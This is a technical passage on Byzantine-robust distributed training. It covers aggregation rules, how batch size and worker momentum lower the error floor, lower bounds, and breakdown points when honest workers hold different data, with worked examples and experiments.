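They also ran an experiment that separated random noise from differences in data. They trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, on 49,990 examples with 50 honest workers and 20 adversaries. In one set of runs, every honest worker had the whole dataset, so the honest gradients differed only because workers drew different examples. All of these runs combined the gradients with the geometric median. SGD stopped short of the minimum whether workers used one example or 50 per step, though it came closer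 with 50. With SAGA, each worker stores an earlier gradient for every example and uses these to correct its new ones, which removes more and more of the noise as training settles. The remaining error then vanished. Since the aggregation rule was the same throughout, the noise caused the error that remained with SGD.

### A guarantee that allows noise at the minimum

In 2017, the same year as Krum's proof, Chen and colleagues published a proof that avoids a ratio condition at the minimum. They divide N examples equally among the workers, and each worker computes its gradient on its entire share in every round. They aim to find the minimum x* of the loss over the whole population from which the examples come. Honest gradients contain errors because each share is only a sample of that population, and these errors do not average out over time because the workers reuse the same data in every round.

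The server sorts the workers into k equal groups, averages the gradients within each group and takes the geometric median of the averages. If there are f adversaries, at most f groups contain one, so most groups have none when k is greater than 2f. With 20 workers and two adversaries, the server could form five groups of four. This divides the noise variance by four but raises the share of contaminated inputs to the median from 10% to as much as 40%. In a model with one parameter, the coefficient on the variance in the bound on the median's squared error rises from 1 to 2, so the bound still falls by half, from σ² to σ²/2. With eight adversaries, the server needs at least 17 groups, so equal groups would contain only one worker each and grouping would not help.

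Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability the aggregate's error is at most

ξ₁ + ξ₂‖x − x*‖

at every x, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are constants that shrink as the amount of data grows. The bound has to hold at every x at once because the workers reuse their data. The model at any step depends on that data and on everything the adversaries have sent, so the proof cannot treat the errors at each step as fresh random noise.

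The first constant, ξ₁, allows for errors at the minimum and sets the error floor. The second, ξ₂, must be small compared with the curvature of the loss. If L = μ = 1, it must be below about 0.27. The gradient's length then equals the distance from the minimum, so the ξ₂ part of the error can be at most about 27% of the gradient's length. The theorem therefore still limits the error relative to the gradient far from the minimum, where such a limit is easiest to meet, but not near the minimum.

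Linear regression shows where the data requirement comes from. Chen and colleagues apply their theorem to a model with d parameters, normally distributed inputs and a measurement error of variance 1. The noise variance of a gradient computed on one example is

d + (d + 1)‖x − x*‖².

The first term is still present at the minimum, so Krum's assumption (iv) fails. The second term corresponds to M = d + 1, and averaging b examples divides it by b, so the requirement κM < 1 becomes b > κ(d + 1). The theorem similarly requires the number of examples per group to be at least a constant times d, with an additional logarithmic factor.

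If this holds and the loss is strongly convex, the distance from the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per round until it is of order √(dk/N). Blanchard and colleagues do not say how fast Krum converges. With k just above 2f, the final error is of order √(df/N), compared with √(d/N) for a single honest machine with all the data. Chen and colleagues suspect that a better algorithm or proof could remove the extra factor of √f.

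The bound on the remaining error, √(df/N), falls with more data per worker but may not fall with more workers. If the fraction of adversaries stays the same and each new worker brings as many examples as the others, f and N grow in proportion, and the bound does not change. The requirement of at least d examples per group is also hard to meet for large models, since a model with a billion parameters would need at least a billion examples in every group. Even then, the theorem would not apply to a neural network, whose loss is generally not convex.

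## Lowering the noise with larger batches and worker momentum

The error floor κσ² is proportional to the noise variance, so an operator can lower the floor by reducing the variance, without improving the aggregation rule or finding the adversaries. Each worker can average its gradient over more examples in a round, using a larger batch, or over several rounds, using momentum. Momentum takes almost no extra computation, but its guarantees require the same workers to remain adversarial throughout training.

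### Larger batches

Averaging gradients over b independent examples divides both the variance and the floor by b. To guarantee progress until the gradient's length is ε, each worker needs more than κσ²/ε² examples per step. In the example with the data points 4 and 6, with 20 workers and two adversaries, each worker needs 13 examples to come within 0.1 of the minimum and about 1,250 to come within 0.01. With eight adversaries, these numbers rise to 200 and 20,000.

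Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, study how best to spend a fixed amount of computation. If the honest workers compute C gradients in total, larger batches leave fewer steps. For SGD with worker momentum, the batch size that minimizes their bound on the average squared gradient is

b* = [ 3cδ(1 + cδn)σ⁴C / (16(1 − δ)L²Δ²n²) ]^(1/3),

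where δ = f/n and Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. The constant c describes the aggregation rule, whose expected squared error is at most cδ times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The best batch size therefore grows with the fraction of adversaries. It grows slowly with the budget, since eight times the computation only doubles it.

They tested this by training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset with eight workers, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Every run made 160 passes through the data. The table gives the test accuracy with the coordinate-wise median.

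| Examples per worker and step | No adversaries | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3% | 86.5% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 90.4% | 89.2% | 66.4% |
| 512 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| 1,024 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 80.9% |

Three adversaries lowered accuracy by 59 percentage points with batches of 32 but by only four points with batches of 512. Without an attack, accuracy falls as batches grow, because the model gets fewer updates: about 31,000 at the smallest size and fewer than 1,000 at the largest. All these workers used momentum with β = 0.9, so momentum at that setting was not enough by itself to prevent the large loss with small batches.

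When the number of adversaries rose from one to three, the best of the six batch sizes tested doubled or quadrupled, depending on the rule. The formula predicts an increase by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. However, it does not explain how strongly batch size affects accuracy. The term in the bound that shrinks most slowly as the amount of computation C grows does not contain the batch size, so with enough computation the choice of batch size should hardly matter.

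Larger batches did not protect Krum against the reversed gradients of *Fall of Empires*. With three adversaries among eight workers, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing, at batch sizes of both 32 and 512. Krum originally required at least 2f + 3 workers, which would be nine here. With eight, it scores each vector by its distances to only three neighbours, and two of a false vector's neighbours are identical copies of it, at distance zero. If the noise is independent across many coordinates and r exceeds about 0.2, a short reversed vector gets the lowest score, so Krum selects it.

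### A lower bound for methods without memory

Any affordable batch leaves some noise, and adversaries can exploit it for as long as the server treats each round separately. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for every method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the vectors within each round, so that the server no longer knew who had sent what. For any such method, there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

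(f/n) σ²/μ.

The proof compares two problems that the server cannot distinguish. In this example, there are 600 workers, of which up to 60 may be adversaries, and μ = σ = 1. In the first problem, every worker is honest and sends x − 7.75 with probability 1/60 and x otherwise. The true gradient is x − 0.13, so the minimum is at 0.13. In the second problem, the 540 honest workers always send x, and the minimum is at 0. In each round, the adversaries draw a number of outliers from the first problem's distribution, ten on average. That many of them send x − 7.75, and the rest send x. The server receives the same mixture of vectors in both problems, so it has no way to determine which minimum is correct.

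The imitation fails if a round needs more outliers than there are adversaries. To make this unlikely over t rounds, the theorem requires f, the number of adversaries, to be at least 4(1 + ln t). For 10,000 rounds this means 41 adversaries, and 60 are enough for more than a million rounds.

A server that records which worker sent each vector can distinguish the two problems. In the first, every worker sends an outlier about once in 60 rounds. In the second, 60 workers send one about once in six rounds, and the other 540 never do. Suppose the server averages each worker's vectors over many rounds at the same x. In the first problem, all the averages approach x − 0.13. In the second, 540 averages equal x exactly and the other 60 approach x − 1.29. A trimmed mean that drops the 60 smallest and 60 largest averages then returns x.

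This defence works only if the same workers are adversaries in every round. If a different 60 could be false in each round, the adversary could spread the outliers at random over all 600 workers, and every worker's record would look as it does in the first problem. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to every method, with or without memory. The 2017 model of Chen and colleagues lets the adversaries change from round to round. In an open network, a peer could get a similar effect by leaving and returning under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which a network open to anyone cannot easily do.

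### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

Worker momentum uses the senders' identities without requiring the server to keep records. In round t, an honest worker computes a gradient gₜ and sends

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ,

starting from m₀ = 0, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient from k rounds ago thus has a weight of (1 − β)βᵏ.

Suppose that the true gradient stays the same and the noise is independent from round to round, with variance σ². After many rounds the weights add up to 1, so the mean of mₜ is the true gradient. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

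(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …)σ² = σ²(1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

Momentum therefore multiplies r by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 at β = 0.9 and 1/199 at β = 0.99. A batch 19 or 199 times as large would have the same effect, but momentum requires no additional gradients. The reduction builds up over time, so at β = 0.99, r falls by a factor of 10 after 10 rounds and 92 after 100.

If r is 10 for plain gradients, no rule can guarantee progress in every round once adversaries make up 8.3% of the workers. When the gradient is steady, momentum raises this limit to about 40% at β = 0.9 and 49% at β = 0.99. Momentum also weakens the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, in which adversaries send false vectors that lie within the spread of the honest ones. At β = 0.9 the honest standard deviation is 4.4 times smaller, so the adversaries have to shrink their shift by the same factor to avoid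 standing out.

Training software usually applies momentum at the server, after aggregation. With ordinary averaging, applying it at the workers would give the same result, because averages over workers and over time can be taken in either order. Robust rules are not linear, so the order matters, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed moving momentum to the workers. Momentum at the server averages outputs that the adversaries have already biased in the same direction.

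In the example with the data points 4 and 6, two adversaries among five workers made a model trained with the median settle at 5.75 instead of 5. Server momentum averages those medians, so the model still settles at 5.75. With worker momentum and a low learning rate, it settles at about 5.2 for β = 0.9 and 5.06 for β = 0.99. The lower bound also applies to server momentum, which retains past outputs but not which worker sent which gradient.

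### When the gradient keeps turning

The factor (1 − β)/(1 + β) assumes a steady gradient. If the gradient changes direction, old and new gradients partly cancel in the average, while their noise does not. El-Mhamdi and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call straightness. Writing gₜ now for the true gradient in round t, the straightness sₜ is twice the sum of βᵏ⟨gₜ, gₜ₋ₖ⟩ over all earlier rounds. Apart from a constant factor, the squared length of the mean momentum vector is the sum of

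β²ᵏ(‖gₜ₋ₖ‖² + sₜ₋ₖ)

over the present and all past rounds. Positive straightness therefore lowers r and negative straightness raises it. For a steady gradient, sₜ approaches 2β/(1 − β) times the squared gradient, or 18 times at β = 0.9, which gives the factor of 1 + 18 = 19. El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the maximum at 1/(1 − β), which would be 10, but this does not follow from their formula.

A gradient that keeps its length but turns by an angle θ in a plane each round shows how much turning is too much. Momentum then multiplies r by

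(1 − 2β cos θ + β²)/(1 − β²),

which is below 1 only if cos θ is greater than β. At β = 0.9, momentum makes r worse if the gradient turns by more than about 26° per round, and at β = 0.99 about 8° is enough. In the extreme case, the learning rate is so high that the model jumps back and forth across a valley and the gradient reverses every round. Momentum with β = 0.9 then multiplies r by 19 instead of dividing it by 19.

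In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' runs, the straightness was positive for about the first dozen steps and then swung between positive and negative. A lower learning rate makes the gradient turn more slowly, so they recommend the highest β and the lowest learning rate that do not harm training when there are no adversaries.

Even a low ratio does not guarantee progress, since the honest workers' momentum vectors may all point in an outdated direction. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) tracks two errors separately. Drift is the distance between an honest worker's momentum vector and the average of the honest workers' vectors, and deviation is the distance between that average and the current true gradient. Raising β reduces the drift, which adversaries exploit, but increases the deviation.

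The proofs balance the two by linking β to the learning rate γ. Momentum averages gradients over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. In that time the model moves about γ/(1 − β) times the length of an update, and the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ, which limits the change to about an eighth of an update's length. Ruan and colleagues use 32 in place of 8, and Farhadkhani and colleagues set β² = 1 − 24Lγ. In all three cases, a smaller learning rate allows averaging over more rounds.

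### How fast training converges

With 1 − β = 8Lγ, the momentum vectors have a variance of about 4Lγσ², so the adversaries' contribution to the squared error is also proportional to γ. Without momentum, it was κσ² whatever the learning rate. The bias now behaves like ordinary noise, which smaller steps can suppress. Ignoring constants, including the rule's own constant c, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

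Δ/(γT) + Lγσ²(1/n + f/n).

The best learning rate is proportional to 1/√T. Substituting it, and leaving out Δ and L, gives the rate that Karimireddy and colleagues prove:

√( σ²(1/n + f/n) / T ).

This tends to zero, so there is no floor when all workers draw from the same data. With no adversaries, it matches the usual rate of distributed SGD, and the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the number of workers. Going from 10 workers to 1,000 cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 100. If a tenth of the workers are adversarial, the same increase cuts it only by a factor of two, because the term f/n stays at 0.1.

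Keeping a record of what each worker sends cannot remove this term. In the two problems behind the lower bound, the outliers can be made so rare that an honest worker has a chance of slightly less than f/n of sending even one during the entire run. About f workers, as many as there could be adversaries, then have a single outlier in their records, and the server cannot tell whether chance or an adversary produced it. Since an outlier has a probability of about f/(nT) per round, the two possible gradients differ by about σ√(f/(nT)). The squared gradient therefore cannot be guaranteed to fall below the order of (f/n)σ²/T, however many workers join. Momentum's rate for non-convex losses is slower than this, but its dependence on f/n has the same cause.

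The first guarantees had large constants. Karimireddy and colleagues apply their theorem to centred clipping, a rule that starts from the previous round's output, limits how far each new vector may lie from it, and averages the results. Their proof covers at most 10% adversaries and has c = 4,000. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove convergence for six standard rules and any f below n/2. Unlike centred clipping, these rules have no setting that depends on σ, although the learning rate in the theorem does. They measure honest disagreement by the largest distance between two honest workers, and they bound that distance by a sum over all honest workers. For minimum-diameter averaging, the term that replaces f/n is of order f²/(n − f), so for a fixed fraction of adversaries their bound gets worse as workers join.

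Ruan and colleagues use the robustness coefficient κ, which avoids this growth. For workers with the same data, their bound is of order

(Δ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T.

The adversaries' term κσ² now shrinks as training proceeds. However, this bound contains σ² where the earlier rate has σ²/n, so it does not show the benefit of having many honest workers.

In theory, large batches and worker momentum require similar amounts of total computation. With a fixed learning rate of about 1/L, reducing the gradient's length to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, each with batches of order (κ + 1/n)σ²/ε². Each worker thus computes on the order of (κ + 1/n)σ²/ε⁴ gradients. Solving momentum's rate for T gives the same order with f/n in place of κ, and for the best rules κ is close to f/n unless adversaries are nearly a majority. Large batches also need far fewer exchanges with the server. In the experiment by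 Yang and colleagues, 160 passes through the data took 315 seconds with batches of 512 and 2,007 seconds with batches of 32.

### Experiments with momentum

Farhadkhani and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them adversarial. Without momentum, some attacks greatly reduced accuracy, especially the one from *A Little Is Enough*. With momentum at β = 0.99, the six robust rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. Centred clipping, which they also tested, was less consistent. High momentum protected it against small shifts but made it much worse against workers that trained on wrong labels.

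Ruan and colleagues tried to separate noise from differences in data, using 17 workers to classify handwritten digits. They compared robust rules with a baseline that used momentum and averaged only the honest workers. In two sets of runs there were no adversaries, so any shortfall came from the rules themselves:

| Examples per step | Workers' data | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
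| 64 | Very different | Below the baseline | About the same as without |
| 1 | Similar | Far below the baseline | Close to the baseline |

Momentum compensated for noise but not for differences in data, as the theory predicts. However, the two sets differ in both batch size and data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either.

In further runs, four of the 17 workers were adversarial, every worker used one example per step, and the workers' data were very different. Momentum reduced the error under all three attacks, but the error stayed above the baseline. These runs did not include batches of 64, so they do not show whether larger batches could replace momentum. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest combining larger batches with momentum, at least when three of eight workers are adversarial.

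### Correcting old gradients

Momentum has to average over only recent gradients, because older ones were computed at earlier parameters. Variance-reduced momentum corrects the older gradients as the model moves. When a worker draws a new example, it computes that example's gradient at both the current and the previous parameters. It adds the difference to its running average to bring the average up to date, then mixes in the new gradient as usual. In the example with the data points 4 and 6, the difference is exactly the distance the model has moved, whichever point the worker draws, so the running average follows the true gradient without lag.

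With this correction, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds instead of 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a million rounds instead of a hundred million. However, the worker must compute two gradients per example, and the gradient of each example must change smoothly with the parameters, whereas ordinary momentum requires only the average gradient to do so.

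In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) obtain the same improvement for workers that send compressed vectors to save bandwidth. Their basic method uses double momentum, in which each worker takes a running average of its running average. They prove that this roughly halves the variance when β is close to 1.

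The halving is less of an advantage than it seems, because the gradients that double momentum averages are also twice as old. At β = 0.9, double momentum divides the variance by about 38, and its gradients have an average age of 18 rounds, compared with nine for single momentum. Single momentum with β = 0.947 has the same average age and divides the variance by 37.

Other variance-reduced methods need only on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but they require a fixed dataset, and several occasionally compute a gradient over all of it. Computing that gradient is practical for the 49,990 examples in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, but not for a language model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens.

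### Noise with infinite variance

If a gradient's errors are occasionally enormous, their variance may be infinite, and the ratio r is then undefined for every batch size. Averaging still helps, though less, as long as the expected value of ‖error‖ᵖ is finite for some p above 1. The typical error of an average of W gradients then shrinks at least as fast as W^(−(1 − 1/p)), up to a constant factor. At p = 1.5, averaging 1,000 gradients is guaranteed to reduce the error about tenfold, up to that factor, compared with about 32-fold when the variance is finite.

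Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, combine worker momentum with normalized steps. The server divides the aggregate by its length, so a very large gradient cannot move the model far in one step. They prove convergence for noise of finite variance and for losses whose gradient may change faster where it is longer. After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient length so far is of order K^(−1/4), plus a floor that vanishes if all workers have the same data. For infinite variance, they only outline how to extend the proof by replacing the lemma that bounds the noise in the momentum vectors.

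The extension is plausible because the rule's error is measured differently. The definition bounds the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean by a coefficient times the average distance of the honest vectors from that mean. This average has a finite expected value even when the variance is infinite.

The drawback is that the coefficient cannot become small, so the bound improves little when there are few adversaries. On the list of n − f zeros and f ones, where a rule must return 0, the honest mean may be f/(n − f), and the average distance from it is then 2f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The coefficient is therefore at least (n − f)/(2(n − 2f)). With one adversary among a thousand workers, this is still above one half, whereas the best κ for squared distances is about 0.001.

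Normalized steps also help with ordinary noise. Yang and colleagues found that normalization raised the median's accuracy from 83.3% to 86.0% when three of the eight workers were adversaries and the batch size was 512.

### Noise added for privacy

The classical conditions are hardest to meet when workers add random noise to hide their data. This privacy noise has the same variance everywhere, whereas sampling noise may vanish at a minimum if the model fits every example. For any fixed batch size, r therefore grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so no condition that bounds r at every x can hold. Guerraoui and colleagues' estimate of more than 5,000 examples per step for a classifier with 25.6 million parameters was a best case because it assumed gradients of the maximum length. For gradients a tenth as long, r is 100 times higher.

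Worker momentum removes the obstacle in principle. Farhadkhani and colleagues allow the noise to have any distribution with mean zero and bounded variance, including noise added deliberately for privacy. Training then converges for any f below n/2, with the privacy noise counted in σ². This holds only if workers rarely need to shorten their gradients before adding the noise, because shortening can bias the gradients.

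Momentum also reduces the batch size needed at a given gradient. The variance of the privacy noise is proportional to 1/b², because a single example has less influence on a larger average, so hiding it takes less noise. Dividing r by 199 therefore allows a batch about 14 times smaller, roughly 350 examples instead of 5,000. The batch still has to grow with √d for larger models.

Longer training does not remove the remaining error for free, because every round reveals a little more about the data. To keep the same total privacy over T rounds, workers have to add noise whose variance grows roughly in proportion to T. The quantity σ²/T in momentum's rate then stops falling, and a floor returns. If v is the added variance divided by T, the bound on the squared gradient levels off at the order of

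√( v(1/n + f/n) ).

Going from 10 workers to 1,000 would lower this floor by 90% if there were no adversaries, but by only about 29% if a tenth of the workers were adversarial.

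## When honest workers hold different data

Worker momentum and larger batches reduce sampling noise because it changes from round to round. If honest workers hold different data, even their exact gradients differ, and these differences persist. In the example with the data points 4 and 6, suppose nine honest workers hold only 4s and nine hold only 6s. They send x − 4 and x − 6, so the variance is 1, as it was when every worker drew from both numbers. But a larger batch now just contains more copies of the same number, and the running averages of two workers with different numbers still end up 2 apart.

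Two adversaries join and send x − 6 in every round. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end keeps nine copies of x − 6 and seven of x − 4, so the model settles at 5.125 instead of 5. An attack on the same rule caused the same error when workers drew their data at random. Momentum could have reduced the error in that case, but it has no effect here. A record of past rounds would not expose the adversaries either, because they behave exactly like honest workers who hold 6s.

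### Measuring the differences with G and B

Many analyses of workers with different data assume that the variance of the honest workers' exact gradients never exceeds a constant G². Allouah and colleagues show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared errors. In their example, a model with parameter x predicts an output b from an input a as ax, and the loss is ½(ax − b)². One worker holds the data point a = 1, b = 0, and the other holds a = 0, b = 1. Their gradients are x and 0, which have a mean of x/2 and a variance of x²/4, so the variance grows without limit as x moves away from 0.

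They instead use (G,B)-dissimilarity, which lets the variance grow with the gradient. If Qᵢ is the loss on worker i's data and Q is the average loss of the h honest workers, the condition is that for every x,

(1/h) Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest workers. The two workers above satisfy this with G = 0 and B = 1, because the variance of their gradients always equals the squared mean gradient. The workers with 4s and 6s satisfy it with G = 1 and B = 0.

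Ruan and colleagues describe G as the discrepancy between the workers' own minima and the common one, and B as the difference in scale between their gradients and the average. At the minimum of Q the last term is zero, so G² must be at least the variance there. Dividing the condition by the squared gradient gives

r ≤ B² + G²/‖∇Q(x)‖².

B² is a noise-to-signal ratio. It limits r where the gradient is large, while the term with G dominates near the minimum. G and B are not unique, since a larger B often allows a smaller G.

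### A limit on every algorithm

Allouah and colleagues proved that these differences limit every algorithm, with or without memory. Their theorem assumes that the average honest loss Q is smooth and μ-strongly convex, and that G is positive. No algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below this breakdown point, the final loss can still exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

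fG² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

The breakdown point has the same form as the one-round trade-off f/n < 1/(2 + r), but it is a stronger result. A run can recover from a few bad rounds, but it may never recover from differences in data, which can be equally harmful in every round.

For 20 workers, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) in the error bound is:

| f | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
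| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | unbounded |

When B² = 2, the unavoidable error is six times as large with four adversaries as with two, and with five no guarantee is possible. When B = 0, the error stays finite with up to nine adversaries.

### Two groups that could each be honest

The proof constructs a set of workers in which either of two groups might be the adversaries. Take n = 20, f = 5 and B² = 2, which is exactly at the breakdown point. The workers' losses are as follows:

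- Five workers have the loss (3μ/2)(x − z)², with a minimum at z.
- Ten workers have a loss of zero for every x.
- Five workers have the loss (3μ/2)x², with a minimum at 0.

If the five workers with a minimum at 0 are adversarial, the average honest loss is (μ/2)(x − z)², which is lowest at z. If the five with a minimum at z are adversarial, the average honest loss is (μ/2)x², which is lowest at 0. In both cases, a third of the honest workers send three times the mean gradient and the rest send zero. The variance of the honest gradients is therefore twice their squared mean, which satisfies the bound with B² = 2, even when G = 0.

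The adversaries follow the server's instructions exactly, using their invented loss. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, however long training runs, and it could not tell the cases apart even if every worker sent its whole loss function. Any answer is at least |z|/2 away from one of the two minima, so in one case the loss is at least μz²/8 above its minimum. Since z can be arbitrarily large, the error has no upper limit. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the excess loss averaged over the two cases is at least μz²/8 for every possible answer.

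Allouah and colleagues give the ten middle workers a slightly curved loss and let z grow as the curvature shrinks. A completely flat loss shortens the proof and also shows that the breakdown occurs when G = 0, a case their theorem does not cover.

With four adversaries, flat losses would no longer satisfy the condition. There would be 12 workers in the middle, so only a quarter of the honest workers would send a nonzero gradient, and the variance would be three times the squared mean. The middle workers therefore need some curvature, which limits how far apart the two possible minima can be. For μ = 1 and G = 1, the construction in the paper has these losses:

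- Four workers have the loss (3/2)(x − 4/3)².
- Twelve workers have the loss x²/6.
- Four workers have the loss (3/2)x².

The average honest loss now has its minimum at 1 or at 0, depending on which group of four is adversarial. If the minimum is at 1, the variance of the honest gradients is (4/3)x² − 4x + 3, and the condition allows up to 1 + 2(x − 1)². The variance reaches this limit at x = 0, so the minima could not be further apart with these curvatures. The server's answer is at least ½ away from one of the two minima, so the corresponding loss at that answer is at least 1/8 above its minimum, which is exactly the theorem's bound.

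### What robust gradient descent achieves

Suppose each honest worker sends its exact gradient and the server uses a rule with robustness coefficient κ. Allouah and colleagues prove that if κB² < 1 and the learning rate is 1/L, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(Q(x₀) − Q*)/((1 − κB²)T).

The proof puts the dissimilarity condition into the descent inequality, in the same way as for sampling noise that depends on the gradient. For a strongly convex loss, the excess loss falls to at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). With the best possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), this equals

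fG² / (2μ(n − (2 + B²)f)),

which is four times the lower bound. The requirement κB² < 1 also turns into f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so the breakdown point is exact.

Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with this coefficient, so they concluded that known methods achieve the best order of error but not the best breakdown point. With 20 workers and B² = 2, κ must be below ½. Their formula for the trimmed mean in *Fixing by Mixing* gives κ = 0.35 for one adversary and 0.84 for two. It therefore guarantees a bounded error against only one adversary, although the breakdown point allows four.

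The trimmed mean does reach the breakdown point if we use its exact coefficient, which is 1/3 for four adversaries. The gap remains for Krum and the median, whose coefficients are at least 0.9 even with one adversary among 20 workers, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them when B² = 2. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the proven coefficient is at best 8f/(n − 2f), which guarantees a bounded error when B² = 2 only if fewer than one worker in 18 is adversarial.

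The factor 1 − κB² also affects training speed. When there are four adversaries, κ = 1/3 and B² = 2, the factor is 1/3, so the part of the bound that shrinks with T takes three times as many rounds to reach a given size as it would if the factor were 1. Allouah and colleagues also saw slower training in their experiments, but they left open whether every method must slow down.

Adversaries can slow the trimmed mean. Suppose 12 honest workers have the loss x²/6 and four have (3/2)x², while four adversaries send huge negative numbers. If x is positive, the rule discards the adversaries' numbers and the four honest gradients of 3x. It returns x/3, although the honest mean is x, so the model moves at a third of its normal speed.

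### The floor that momentum leaves

When workers use mini-batches, sampling noise adds to the differences in data. Worker momentum removes the noise variance σ² from the error floor that Ruan and colleagues derived, which leaves a floor of order

κG²/(1 − κB²).

Equation 5 of their paper has G and B swapped, although the corollary just before it has them in the correct order. The printed equation would make the floor zero whenever B = 0, which contradicts the example with 4s and 6s, where B = 0 but the model still settles in the wrong place.

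Their lower bound relies on an artificial aggregation rule and is of the same order as this floor for every κ. If κ is much larger than f/(n − 2f), their bound is higher than the one in *Robust Distributed Learning*, but the latter applies to every algorithm.

They tested the prediction by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers whose data differed. Momentum improved the results with and without attacks, but they still fell short of a baseline that averaged only the honest workers. Each batch contained only four examples, so some of the shortfall may have come from sampling noise. Their runs on handwritten digits, with batches of 64, are clearer evidence because a gap remained there too and momentum barely changed it.

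### Bounding B for convex losses

If every honest worker's loss is convex, the curvature of the losses limits B. Let L_max be the largest smoothness constant among the honest workers' losses. Allouah and colleagues prove that (G,B)-dissimilarity then holds with

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1,

and with G² equal to twice the average squared length of the honest gradients at the minimum x* of Q.

The proof splits each worker's gradient at x into its gradient at x* and the change between the two points. The factors of 2 arise because the squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths. For convex, smooth losses, the average squared change is at most 2L_max(Q(x) − Q(x*)), which strong convexity bounds by (L_max/μ)‖∇Q(x)‖². The −1 appears because the variance is the average squared length of the gradients minus the squared length of the average gradient.

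Substituting this B² into the breakdown point shows that the best rules have a bounded error whenever

f/n < μ/(μ + 2L_max).

If L_max is 100 times μ, this guarantees tolerance of about 0.5% adversaries. The real tolerance may be much higher, because the formula gives only an upper bound on B². Workers with identical data have B = 0 and can tolerate any minority of adversaries, but the formula never gives a B² below 1, so it never guarantees tolerance of more than a third adversaries.

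In the two-worker least-squares example, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, while the true value is 1. Both workers' gradients are zero at the minimum, so the proof does not need the factor of 2, and without it the formula gives 1. When the gradients at the minimum are not zero, a less even split in the same inequality brings B² close to L_max/μ − 1 but makes G larger. The smaller B² nearly doubles the guaranteed fraction when L_max is much larger than μ.

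### One digit per worker

Allouah and colleagues tested for a breakdown point on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, trained a logistic regression model for 500 steps alongside one to nine adversaries who sent reversed gradients. The honest workers used all their data in every step, so there was no sampling noise. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing, followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than about a quarter of the workers were adversarial.

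Three adversaries make up 23% of the workers in this test and four make up 29%, so the threshold could be anywhere between these. If the threshold were exactly 1/(2 + B²), B² would be between 1.5 and 2.3.

The result fits the theory but does not confirm the formula. In logistic regression on a fixed set of images, the differences between workers' gradients are bounded, so the condition also holds with B = 0 and a large enough G. The breakdown point is then one half. The runs may have failed because the error floor was too high to be useful, not because the error was unbounded. The data were also an extreme case, since only one honest worker held each digit. A rule that can ignore four workers can therefore lose four of the ten digits.

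Even when a constant bound exists, allowing a positive B can give a much better guarantee. For the same type of model, Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B at 101 points on a line from the minimum to a distant point. For each number of adversaries, they chose the pair that gave the lowest error bound, which was far below the bound with B = 0. These estimates do not prove that the condition holds everywhere, because differences may be larger away from the line.

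The experiments also covered least-squares regression, where a constant bound generally fails. With three adversaries and seven honest workers who held one data point each, training with mixing followed by the trimmed mean succeeded under four attacks. In a larger test with 20 honest workers, the theoretical bound rose with the number of adversaries much as the measured error did. But when more than a quarter of the workers were adversarial, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it did not guarantee any improvement.

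### When exact recovery is possible

If G = 0 and the fraction of adversaries is below the breakdown point, the floor disappears and the server can find the exact minimum. An older condition for exact recovery doesn't use G or B. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) proved that exact recovery is possible if and only if the workers' losses have a property called 2f-redundancy. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) defines this to mean that the total loss of any n − f workers has the same minima as the total loss of any n − 2f or more of those workers.

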